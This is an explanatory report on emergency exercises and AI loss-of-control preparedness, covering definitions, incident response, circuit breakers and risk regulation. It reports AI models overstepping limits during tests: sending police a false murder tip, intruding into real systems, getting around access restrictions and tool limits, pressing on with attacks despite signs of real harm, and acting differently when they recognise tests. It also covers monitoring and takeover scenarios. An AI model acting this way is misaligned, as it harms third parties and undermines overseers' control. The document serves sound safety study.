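The draft bill shows that an exercise can be useful even when the next pandemic is a different disease. The other rows show how easily a finding can remain unresolved after the people who recorded it have left. In the invented dispatch service, managers could guard against this by giving each finding a named owner and a date. They could then close it only when a later drill shows that the fix works, not when someone notes that the plan has been updated.

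The 2025 exercise, Pegasus, was the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. It involved every government department and the devolved governments, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). On 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Officials deliberately chose a disease unlike those in earlier pandemics, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026). This was a sensible correction after a decade of planning for flu.

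Local bodies also had a larger part in Pegasus than in Cygnus. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, had joined Cygnus, according to The MJ, a local government magazine. All of the forums in England were due to join Pegasus, but their participation was fairly light. *Exercise Pegasus* (Morton and Ghosh, 2026), a report to Kent's councillors, records that the organisers asked forums to complete a workbook for each phase. Completing a workbook can reveal that guidance is missing, but it doesn't test whether a county could distribute masks to its care homes.

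The government has published only early findings from Pegasus. They include a need for clearer decision-making roles, better guidance, particularly for local responders, and more work on which protective measures suit which kind of disease. Preparing emergency powers proved useful. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 forums had already raised the problem of inconsistent guidance during Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus.

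The objectives that Morton and Ghosh list for Pegasus, such as examining how services would scale up, include no pass mark, so nobody can say whether the country passed or failed. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that a recovery phase would follow in the summer and a full report in the winter, according to Hansard's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026). Pegasus also used only one disease. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises British resilience plans for treating crises one at a time, when several could happen together or set one another off. An exercise with a pandemic and a cyberattack in the same week would test how well the plans handle simultaneous crises.

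### Exercises for AI emergencies

No government has experienced an emergency caused by highly capable AI acting on its own, so rehearsals have to start from invented scenarios. RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series of "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but a common one is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025.

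Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants did not know who was responsible. In the next stage, a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. They then had to recommend a response.

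The four groups had 50 places in total. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The share of officials ranged from one of 12 people in one run to all 11 in another.

In all four runs, the response depended on who participants thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter further aggression, for instance around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they saw no way to do both. They therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down everything. In two runs they could not agree on what to ask of the public,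 because civilians who destroyed dangerous robots might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

These results are useful as a list of questions to settle in advance. They are little evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND's team wrote it into the scenario, and they don't show that the capabilities participants wished for would work. The exercise had no pass criterion, and RAND analysts decided which parts of the discussion mattered most. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities available to participants. Comparing groups with and without a tracing tool could show whether the tool changes decisions, but only if the groups were otherwise alike, which the first four were not.

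AI companies hold exercises too, but they have published much less about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They were largely rehearsing the political aftermath, and assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the laws that leaders would turn to after a disaster.

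OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi names no participants and gives no dates or results, so the only known lessons are the planners' expectations, for example that an economy dependent on AI investment would make a slowdown costly. Preparing for Congress also differs from preparing to contain an AI system. The companies may well practise containment separately, but outsiders can't tell whether their engineers have rehearsed cutting off a model, how long it took, or whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

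## Preparing for loss of control over AI systems

Someone has to decide what would justify cutting off a model before engineers can rehearse doing it. Researchers and officials define loss of control over AI so differently that an incident can meet one definition and fall far short of another.

### Competing definitions

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The earlier wording, "no clear path to regaining control", did not separate these two cases. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases his plan on the newer definition because the cases need different preparation. People need a plan for regaining control where that is still possible, but where it is impossible,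 only measures taken beforehand could have helped.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) covers a wider range. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, drew 12 scenarios from 130 publications and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Its researchers then proposed three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that the US government uses to mark a national-level event.
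- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

A permanent loss of control that left people alive would fit neither of the last two degrees on Apollo's scale, which Apollo describes as approximate. Bengio and colleagues would still count it as loss of control.

Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, define loss of control by its conditions instead of its outcomes. Gruetzemacher lists their conditions as misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Roughly, a system has to pursue something its operators do not want, resist or escape correction, and have enough access or resources for this to matter. RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give a fourth definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of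 Control Incidents*. They describe situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies it as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A person would probably take the last rule to cover lying to the police, but that list does not mention false statements.

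The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who vet tips. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The company shut down the automated testing process responsible and turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

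The tip was one of several cases the company disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact, and did not name the organisations. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications, but this comes from a small trade site and should be treated as provisional.

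The false tip would count differently under the four definitions:

| Definition | Does the tip count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | Anthropic could stop the process easily once it knew |
| Apollo Research | As a deviation | The harm was small and easy to interrupt |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Probably not | The model had access to a real website, but nobody has reported that it resisted correction |
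| RAND | Arguably | Oversight failed to constrain the model, but the consequences were minor |

The two strictest definitions help a government decide when to use emergency powers, which a spam message would not justify, but they are less useful for deciding what to investigate. Anthropic could have stopped the testing process at any time during those 72 days, but did not know it needed to. An organisation that studied only catastrophic cases would learn nothing from this incident, much as Knight Capital learned too little from its $7.5 million loss the year before its collapse.

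### From detection to recovery

Gruetzemacher divides incident management into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery, a sequence close to the one security teams use for cyberattacks. His framework covers only the last three stages. Anthropic's incidents provide some evidence on all five.

Anthropic was slow to detect unauthorised access by its models even when it was looking for it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that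 the search missed and that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. With only about one serious incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, a flag from the first scan could justify a closer look but not a shutdown. The review is also open to common-cause failure, because Claude may share the blind spots of the Claude models whose actions it reviews.

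Anthropic has since added an automatic stop for containment, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A program watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would take seconds, compared with weeks for a search of old transcripts, but the program can stop only what it recognises.

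Removing the cause is harder, partly because there may be several. Correcting the misconfiguration would have prevented the four intrusions, but the model's behavior may be another cause. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Properly isolating the test environment limits the harm this tendency can do but does not remove the tendency.

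For recovery, Anthropic says it will keep internet access off in internal tests until it has confirmed that its measures "reliably catch behaviours like these". A numerical standard would make reliability easier to judge. By the same calculation as for emergency drills, monitors would have to catch about 300 independent test cases in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 percent. Even that result would be weak evidence about real use if models behave differently when they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

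### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's main proposal is to contain accidental and adversarial loss of control differently. Accidental loss of control comes from the way systems interact, for example when many trading agents react to one another faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems ends the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and are quick to reset. In adversarial cases, where an AI system works against the people trying to control it, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each authorised by more senior officials than the last and kept in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

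He combines this split with three classes of severity, based on how much infrastructure the response disrupts:

| Class | Disruption | Accidental cases | Adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, required human approvals | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
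| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure such as networks and data centres | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an internationally coordinated response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border systems | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects |

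All of Anthropic's responses were in Class 0. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic breakers in Class 2, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

The circuit-breaker half of the scheme has the stronger precedents, since stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors use automatic stops. However, Gruetzemacher's category of accidental loss of control also includes a slow form, in which a society depends on AI for years and people lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit breaker would help little there, because no sudden event would trip it, and tripping it would force people to work without the skills they had lost. In the hypothetical dispatch service, the monthly shift in which staff rank calls using printed questions would be better protection.

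He also wants breakers to fail safe, so that tampering with one disconnects the system. This suits a trading program, but in a hospital or an ambulance service, disconnection is safe only if a working fallback is ready.

Apollo's researchers would limit what a system can reach before anything goes wrong. They advise organisations to examine where they deploy a system, what actions are open to it, and which of those it has permission to take. In the invented dispatch service, an AI agent that phones patients after minor incidents needs a list of numbers and a telephone line. It does not need permission to reassign vehicles or edit the crew list. Without those permissions, a fault in the agent could not disable dispatch, though it might upset patients.

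Apollo expects commercial and military pressure to loosen such limits over time. Society could then reach what it calls a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. Each later change to a system's abilities or permissions would carry some chance of disaster. If that chance were 1 percent, a figure invented for illustration, at least one disaster would become more likely than not after about 70 changes. A record of safe changes is therefore poor reassurance, but nobody knows the true probability, and it could be far lower.

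### When the cause is unclear

Responders may not know whether a case is accidental or adversarial. The intrusions Anthropic described fit neither category well. The company says the models never tried to hide what they did, kept to their assigned exercises, and sometimes tried to stop the task, which does not look adversarial. But the models also chose to attack systems, so the intrusions were not simply accidents caused by systems interacting too quickly.

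The same difficulty arose without a misconfiguration in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

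Outside a test, responders would also have to consider that a person might be directing the system. In RAND's tabletop exercises, participants wanted to deter China if it was behind an attack, and to work with China if a rogue AI was responsible. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to distinguish his two kinds of case during detection.

Responders can manage the uncertainty by separating the decision to stop a system from the decision to restart it. Whatever the cause, they can first cut the system's connections, preserve the records and switch to the fallback. They can then treat the case as adversarial when deciding whether to reconnect, because restarting too late usually does less harm than restarting a system that is still working against them. This may not hold for services that keep people alive, which managers would have to restore first, on separate equipment.

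### The harm from a shutdown

A shutdown makes sense if

probability that the threat is real × damage the shutdown would prevent > damage the shutdown would cause

Suppose a shutdown would cause $10 billion of damage but prevent $200 billion of damage if control over an AI system had been lost. Officials should then order the shutdown once the probability of a loss of control exceeds 5 percent. If better preparation halved the damage from the shutdown, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent, and officials could act on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher makes this argument without the numbers. He calls such preparation "resilience to containment measures" and gives priority to food, medicines and backup power.

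In the invented dispatch service, suppose the government shuts down the cloud provider's data centre for 24 hours to contain an AI system. Using paper, staff handle 30 of the 50 calls that arrive each hour, so 480 callers are waiting at the end of the day. Clearing the queue takes another two days, and the total delay is 17,280 call-hours, 36 times as much as in a four-hour outage. If staff could handle 40 calls an hour on paper, the total would be 5,760 call-hours. But if the government also shut down the telephone network, neither total would apply, because the paper fallback needs telephones too.

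Gruetzemacher also suggests that officials move up to the next class of containment when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage that containment would cause. This rule is sensible for harm that builds up steadily. Officials who wait for $10 billion of damage before ordering a $10 billion shutdown lose $20 billion in total, at most twice what they would have lost with perfect foresight. The rule works badly if the system does little visible damage until it is too late to contain. In that case, officials have to act on an uncertain forecast of the damage.

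Gruetzemacher writes that the response should work even if detection and verification work poorly. But he requires extremely confident verification before a Class 2 shutdown, and he concedes that officials may be unable to get that verification quickly. Somani and colleagues found that even milder responses lack a trigger because there are no clear thresholds for treating a loss-of-control incident as an emergency. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

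### What governments have prepared

British ministers answered two written questions about loss of control in early 2026. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered one about whether the next National Risk Register, which officials use to prepare for emergencies, would include such scenarios. He said the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and that the science and technology department's own register of AI risks includes loss of control. He did not commit to adding loss of control to the national register.

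The other question was which mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with their operators' goals. He named no mechanism for coordinating a response. One may exist that he chose not to mention, but the research he cited is mainly about understanding and preventing loss of control, not about what ministers would do if it happened.

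China has more of the structure in place, at least on paper. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the same four phases as China's response to natural disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

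Zhang and colleagues still call the mechanisms for emergency preparedness "underdeveloped". Current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, and the committee's framework that names loss of control is not binding. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model passes set thresholds of dangerous capability. They compare these commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The commitments would strengthen the first two phases but do less for response and recovery.

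Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tier those models have reached so far. This is a useful step towards a shared plan because it gives authorities time to prepare.

In the United States, the best-known proposal for a compulsory kill switch was California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A narrower law that he signed a year later requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developers' control, but does not require a kill switch. (The White House has since told AI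 companies to report security incidents, Slashdot notes.)

A kill switch can work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic's response to the US export controls of June 2026 showed this, but customers in the US and abroad lost access together, which showed how blunt such a switch can be. The California bill directed developers to consider how a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it could not give those users a fallback.

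A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. A switch that works only on closed models may therefore offer just a few months of protection against any particular capability. Somebody also has to know when to use the switch, and if Anthropic had needed one on 18 July, it would not have found out until 28 September.

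Switching off a system that has spread across borders would take international cooperation. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help with the problem RAND's participants faced, because each government could tell the other that it was not behind an attack. The other government might not believe the denial, but technical evidence that both sides had agreed beforehand to accept would make it more credible.

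### Doubts about the scenarios

Some researchers think discussions of loss of control exaggerate the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. They argue that people decide how much power to give a system, and can restrain a capable one with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and circuit breakers. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid products they cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through important work slowly enough for people to learn to manage it.

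In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) question the experiments behind many of the warnings about loss of control. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. They ask for proper control conditions and clearer theories before anyone concludes that a model is plotting against its developers. Most of them worked in the field themselves, at the UK AI Security Institute.

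The 2026 incidents offer some evidence for each side. A spam filter stopped the false tip, the sort of ordinary defence that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and Anthropic found no concealment in the intrusions it examined. But the actions were taken against real organisations, so the incidents are harder to dismiss as laboratory artefacts. They also happened at companies and institutes that specialise in AI safety, which suggests that wanting to keep control of a system is not enough.

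Preparation can begin before this dispute is settled. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend investing in resilience, and so does Gruetzemacher, who takes the extreme scenarios far more seriously. But there is still little evidence that such measures work against harms from AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

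The dilemma is less severe for measures with other uses. A hospital that can run without its cloud software is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty update or a supplier's withdrawal, whatever happens with AI. Standing authority to shut down a national network has few other benefits and could do great damage if officials used it by mistake, so granting it requires much stronger evidence and more safeguards.

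## Assigning duties, powers and costs

Risk governance is the set of institutions and procedures a society uses to decide which risks to accept, who manages them and who pays. If a company's AI system could cause an emergency, the company, the minister who can shut down a network and the hospital that would have to work without it may each expect the others to pay for precautions.

### The IRGC framework

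One widely used framework comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation. In its revised version, IRGC (2017) divides the work into four linked stages:

- In pre-assessment, the people involved agree what the risk is and where its boundaries lie.
- In appraisal, scientists estimate the possible harm, and a separate "concern assessment" records what different groups value and fear.
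- In characterisation and evaluation, decision-makers judge the risk acceptable as it is, tolerable if someone reduces it, or intolerable.
- In management, they choose measures, carry them out and check the results.

IRGC wants different people to be responsible for appraisal and management, so that managers cannot shape the evidence by which others judge them. In the Robodebt case, officials with an interest in keeping the scheme also controlled what Cabinet and the Ombudsman heard about it. In the hypothetical dispatch service, the analysts who count missed strokes should not report to the manager who bought the software.

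The framework also sorts risks by what people know about them. A simple risk, such as car accidents, may have an uncontroversial remedy, such as seat belts. A complex risk has causes that are hard to trace, and an uncertain one lacks good data, so research can help with both. An ambiguous risk divides people because their values differ, as with genetically modified crops in Europe. More data may not settle such a dispute, and IRGC recommends involving more of the people affected.

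IRGC's example of good practice is the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were low. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and the stock recovered by 2003 without a closure. IRGC largely credits the recovery to combining the science with fishermen's concerns. But the regulators had also lived through the first collapse, so the case does not show how much the consultation contributed.

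### Seven steps for systemic risks

IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) adapt the framework to risks that spread through connected systems. Applied to the invented dispatch service, the seven steps might look like this:

| Step | In the invented service |
|---|---|
| 1. Explore the system and its boundaries | Managers list suppliers, hospitals and neighbouring regions, and notice that every region is moving to the same cloud provider. |
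| 2. Develop scenarios | They describe how an outage, a heatwave and rising demand could combine, including unlikely cases. |
| 3. Set goals and the tolerable level of risk | The board decides the longest delay it will accept and what kind of service it wants in ten years. |
| 4. Develop strategies with others | The regions, the hospitals and the provider agree who will take which calls. |
| 5. Address unexpected barriers and sudden shifts | Managers discover that a neighbour's staff contracts do not allow transfers, and renegotiate. |
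| 6. Decide, test and implement | Two regions try the transfers, then the board assigns the work and pays for it. |
| 7. Monitor, learn and adapt | The regions review the agreement on a fixed date, using evidence they chose in advance. |

The order can change, and an organisation already in a crisis can start at the fifth step.

Much of this is ordinary risk management. The fourth step is the main addition, because organisations usually treat their surroundings as given and reduce their own exposure. IRGC argues that this approach cannot work for systemic risks, where everyone is responsible for part of the system and nobody has the authority to act on the whole. The hypothetical service, for example, can print paper cards by itself, but it cannot stop its neighbours from choosing the same provider.

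The guidelines also allow for changing a system instead of restoring it, and for writing rules that officials must revise as they learn. The Netherlands manages floods and the United States sets air-quality standards this way. But regular revision means that a company deciding on a 30-year investment cannot know what the rules will be.

In the IRGC guidelines, a "navigator" coordinates the steps and brings in outsiders but has no authority over the budget. IRGC acknowledges that leaders may underinvest in preparing for distant threats, or assume that the trouble will come after they have left. The guidelines are therefore most useful to organisations that already want to cooperate.

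### Supplementing risk assessment

IRGC describes risk assessment as working up from data about hazards, and resilience analysis as working down from the functions a system must keep. *An Introduction to 2nd Volume of the Resource Guide on Resilience* (Linkov, Florin and Trump, 2018) presents resilience as a supplement to risk assessment where analysts cannot list the threats. Resilience comes closest to replacing risk assessment in setting an impact tolerance, which does not depend on how likely a disruption is.

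Researchers disagree about whether the same people should manage risk and resilience. Linkov, Trump and Keisler (2018), in *Risk and resilience must be independently managed*, favour separating the two. Aven, Guikema and colleagues (2022), in *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience*, reply that the case for separation rests on outdated ideas about risk science.

The invented dispatch service gives a reason to prefer integration. A four-hour outage causes 480 call-hours of delay. A team working on prevention finds that halving the outage would save 360 call-hours, and a team working on recovery finds that a better paper fallback would save 320. Both measures together would save 440, because the better fallback saves only 80 once the outage is cut to two hours. Adding the teams' separate estimates would give 680, which is more than the whole delay. Separate teams could easily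 buy both measures when one would be enough.

Resilience also has less of an advantage against unknown threats than its supporters sometimes suggest. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* judges risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable for the threats in its title. It points out that if people know nothing at all about a threat, they can analyse neither the risk nor a system's resilience to it. Even a simple fallback such as the paper cards relies on a guess about what will survive, in this case the telephones.

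### Why operators underinvest

An operator tends to buy too little protection if it pays for a safeguard but bears only part of the loss the safeguard prevents. Suppose the cloud provider in the invented example has one four-hour outage a year. A second, independent system would cost £300,000 a year and prevent four outages in five. Each outage does £1 million of harm, and the provider pays £100,000 of that in compensation.

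| | The provider's test | Society's test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per outage | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Loss prevented per year (0.8 outages) | £80,000 | £800,000 |
| Cost per year | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Net gain per year | −£220,000 | £500,000 |

The provider would be rational to refuse. To change the provider's decision, a government could raise its liability to at least £375,000 per outage, pay it at least £220,000 a year, or require the second system by law.

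The customers could in principle pay instead. If ten of them share the remaining £900,000 of harm equally, the second system is worth £72,000 a year to each. Four customers together could cover the provider's £220,000 shortfall, but none would do so alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. IRGC calls this the free-rider position and says that incentives have to work without requiring people to change their nature.

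The gap between private and social value also appears outside technology. IRGC cites a cost-benefit analysis of shrimp farms that replaced mangrove forests in Southeast Asia. The farms were profitable, but losing the forests cost society more than the farms earned. In the 2004 tsunami, coasts that had kept their mangroves suffered less harm.

Liability is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If an outage could do £10 billion of harm and the provider is worth £1 billion, the provider stands to lose at most a tenth of that amount in court. Legal requirements can fill the gap, but regulators need to apply society's test to them. If the second system cost £900,000 a year, requiring it would waste money.

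### How five sets of rules assign duties

Legislators and regulators have turned these principles into duties in different ways:

| Rules | Who they cover | Main duties | Checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and some investment firms | Identify important services, set impact tolerances, map dependencies and test severe scenarios | The board approves a self-assessment, which supervisors can demand | Firms have had to stay within their tolerances since March 2025 |
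| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Most kinds of financial firm, and their critical technology suppliers | Manage IT risk, report major incidents, test systems, plan exits from suppliers and keep a register of contracts | National supervisors oversee firms; EU authorities oversee critical suppliers | It has applied since January 2025 |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that governments name as critical, in sectors such as energy, health and water | Assess all kinds of risk, take protective measures and report serious disruptions within 24 hours | National authorities inspect, order audits and set penalties | Governments had until July 2026 to name operators, many of whose own deadlines fall in 2027 |
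| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign its safety chapter, for their most capable models | Assess risks including loss of control, set limits and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office | The code is voluntary, but the Commission's power to fine under the AI Act began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | It took effect in January 2026 |

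The UK rules leave the most discretion to the firm, which sets its own tolerance and has to defend it. This suits services that differ widely, but a firm could set a generous tolerance to make compliance easy. Holding individuals personally accountable is one check on this. Under older rules, UK regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million in 2022 for a failed computer migration four years earlier, and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

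It is harder to tell whether the newer rules have reduced disruption. In March 2025, Parliament's Treasury Committee reported at least 803 hours of unplanned outages at nine large banks and building societies over about two years. That figure is a useful baseline because it covers the period before firms had to stay within their tolerances. A later fall in outages would be encouraging, but it could also happen because banks replaced old systems for other reasons.

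DORA's register of contracts lets regulators see how many firms depend on the same supplier. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every data check. By November 2025, however, EU authorities had used registers to designate 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is some evidence that DORA has improved regulators' information, but there is no evidence yet that it has reduced failures.

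The Critical Entities Resilience Directive depends on national governments to carry it out. In November 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states for not fully writing it into national law on time. Many operators will not have to show results until 2027, so it is too early to judge the directive's effect.

The EU code treats loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and companies are meant to assess that risk before anything happens. SB 53 also includes a planning duty, but it makes loss of control a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate provision covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

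The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police would probably not have required a report under either SB 53 or the EU code, because it injured nobody and did no serious damage. The reporting deadlines would not have sped up its discovery either, because SB 53's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover this one. The EU code partly addresses this by asking companies to look for incidents. From January 2027, California's emergency office has to publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, which should give outsiders a better idea of what companies disclose.

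### Resilience as a source of advantage

Companies may resist such duties because they expect safety measures to slow them down. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can make a company or country more competitive. He extends Perrow's theory to AI and expects "normal AI accidents" wherever people put fast, unpredictable agents into systems that are already complex and tightly coupled. AI's net benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, is therefore what counts in the long run.

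Jackson describes the development of advanced AI as a sprint and its use afterwards as a marathon. The winner of the sprint starts collecting benefits first, but a runner-up that suffers less damage may collect more in the end. His illustration gives the runner-up costs that are 5 percent lower. With invented figures, suppose AI brings each of them 100 units of benefit a year and the runner-up starts five years late:

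| Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years from the leader's start until the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 405 |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | 72 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 10 |
| 104 | −4 | 1.2 | Ahead from the beginning |

The argument is strong only if accidents consume nearly all the benefits of AI. Jackson recognises that resilience matters less in the milder futures, but he does not say which future is likely. The figures also leave out the cost of resilience. In the third row, the runner-up loses its advantage if resilience costs it more than 4.75 units a year.

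Resilience can be worth paying for even when the saving is too small to decide a race. In the first row, it saves one unit a year, so it is worth buying at half a unit. This argument suits most companies and countries better, because they are not competing to build the most advanced AI. Jackson adds that they may suffer from other people's accidents whether or not they adopt it.

He finds that the AI strategies of the United States and China mention managing risk but do not treat it as a source of national advantage. Risk management may also be falling behind in practice. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude in *Load-Bearing* that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

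### The case for societal resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They argue that making each model safe is therefore only part of the defence, and that society must also withstand the models that are misused or go wrong. They call resilience the most neglected part of that defence and want it to become central.

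An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), similarly argued that controlling which systems people build becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Society can instead reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. For an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital, that could mean protecting computers better beforehand and restoring data from tested backups afterwards.

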